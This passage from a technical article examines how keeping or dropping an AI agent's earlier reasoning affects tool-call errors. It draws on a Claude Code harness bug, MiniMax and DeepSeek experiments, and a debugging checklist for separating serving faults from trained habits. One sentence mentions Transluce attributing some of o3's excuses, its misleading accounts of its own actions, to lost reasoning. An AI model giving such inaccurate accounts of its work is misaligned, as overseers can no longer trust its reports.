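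The later technical report claims particularly large effects on deep search and software engineering but gives no figures, and its wording suggests that removing the reasoning *improved* the results. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads it as saying that removal lowered performance. Given its 2025 scores, MiniMax surely meant this.

These scores don't isolate the value of the information in the reasoning. MiniMax designed M2 to keep its reasoning, so removing it also leaves a history unlike the ones M2 learned from. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than bad tool calls.

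According to MiniMax, many applications dropped the model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it back. Anthropic's interface had one, but many developers did not use that interface with other companies' models. MiniMax now returns the reasoning in a separate field, which the application must include in its next request. Moonshot's API checks that applications also send back Kimi's reasoning.

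When to drop a model's earlier reasoning depends on the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to keep the reasoning while the model is still making tool calls and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. A harness would break this rule if it dropped reasoning after every call or never dropped it. The rule also prevents the model from seeing how it reached an earlier answer, which Transluce blamed for some of o3's excuses.

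### A Claude Code fault that removed reasoning

In spring 2026, a fault in the harness of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made the agent repeatedly lose its reasoning. Anthropic found no problem with its API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the history so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits and calls. On 26 March, the company released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server no longer had the conversation in its cache and had to process it again, so a shorter history would save money.

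A bug made Claude Code keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn of such a session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning for the current task. Users complained that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Changing the history every turn also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes used up customers' limits faster.

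The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. It had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed thinking also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic gives no error rates for the period, so the size of the effect is unknown. For the first twelve days, Claude Code also ran with a lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic had introduced on 4 March and reversed on 7 April. That change may have caused some of the complaints. The symptoms still fit the loss of reasoning well, since an agent that cannot see why it made a call may well repeat it.

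### Fewer errors in Pi without old reasoning

In the Pi case, Opus 4.8 added invented keys about half as often when Ronacher removed its earlier reasoning. This seems to contradict the findings above, but he counted rejected calls, while MiniMax counted completed tasks. The rejected edits he inspected were otherwise correct, so removing the reasoning could make the agent's calls valid more often and still make it worse at choosing edits. He did not report whether the agent solved the task as often without its earlier reasoning.

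A history can affect the form of a call without adding anything useful to its content. For example, K2 copied the wrong style of identifier from earlier calls. Old reasoning might affect Claude's calls similarly.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that an agent's old reasoning is most valuable while it is the only record of a conclusion. Once the agent has written the conclusion into code or a file, or a tool has returned the same information, the reasoning becomes easier to replace.

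Researchers tested the effect of removing an agent's earlier reasoning by having DeepSeek V4 Flash continue tasks from fixed points. With the full history, the agent scored 0.872 on a rule-based measure. It scored the same with only the latest reasoning, 0.760 without the latest reasoning, and 0.675 with no reasoning. In another test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk left the score at 0.759. When the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error.

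Their results on whole tasks are less clear. On 80 tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8. Almost all of the gain came from security and web tasks, while the score on the 20 coding tasks went from 69.1 to 69.2. Randomly deleting 5% of the reasoning lowered the coding score by 9.3 points. It is hard to see why a small deletion should do more harm than a complete one, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. On a larger set with 80 coding tasks, their method of removing only the most predictable passages lowered the coding score from 77.0 to 70.6.

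Opus 4.8 in Pi had already read the files, so the visible history contained much of what it needed for the edit. The same was true in the tests by Wang and colleagues where clearing the reasoning did no damage. The Claude Code fault removed Claude's reasoning throughout affected users' sessions, including conclusions that Claude had not yet acted on. A harness could drop the reasoning behind completed edits and keep the reasoning behind unfinished ones, but it would first have to recognise which conclusions the agent had recorded elsewhere.

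### Telling a serving fault from a trained habit

A developer who sees repeated bad calls can find out whether the model or the software is responsible. Each step below removes one possible source of the error:

1. **Save and replay the request.** The saved copy should include the full history, the tool schemas and the sampling settings. One clean replay proves little. If the true error rate is 1%, even 300 replays have about a 5% chance of showing no error (0.99³⁰⁰).
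2. **Use the same weights on a reference implementation.** For Kimi, this is Moonshot's API. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* serves a similar purpose for gpt-oss, and addresses developers who want to test a host as well as the hosts themselves. The developer should find out what else the reference does, since Moonshot's API renames identifiers and blocks undeclared tools.
3. **Log the raw tokens.** The developer needs the tokens that enter the model and the tokens that leave it. Comparing the two servers' prompts exposes a faulty template or missing reasoning. Comparing the raw output with the parsed call exposes a faulty parser. If the host doesn't provide tokens, the developer can build the prompt separately and send it as plain text, as the vLLM investigation did.
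4. **Switch constrained decoding on and off.** Both servers should use the same setting in each comparison. A mask can hide a bad habit in the model, so the test with the mask off matters most for finding the cause.

| Result with constrained decoding off | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The two servers' prompts differ, and correcting the prompt removes the error | Chat template or treatment of the history |
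| The raw output contains a sound call, but the harness receives none or a different one | Parser |
| The prompts match, but the error appears on only one server | Sampling settings, numerical precision or a caching fault |
| The prompts are correct and match, and the raw output contains the error on both servers | A habit in the weights |

If turning on the mask fixes an error, the developer still does not know what caused it, because the mask removes an invented key whatever the cause.

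A mismatch in numerical precision, like the one Arctic-SWE's developers found in training, can be hard to spot because the prompt and parser both work. The mismatch changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, so it may take many replays to see a difference in the error rate.

For a closed model such as Claude, only the provider can complete steps 2 and 3. Ronacher could not inspect the tokens that Opus 4.8 received or wrote. A Pi developer can still save the outgoing request and check whether its schema forbids extra keys, which could rule out the fault that Pi later fixed. The developer can also send the same request to Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. Similar error rates would make a fault at one host less likely, although the two services may share some software.
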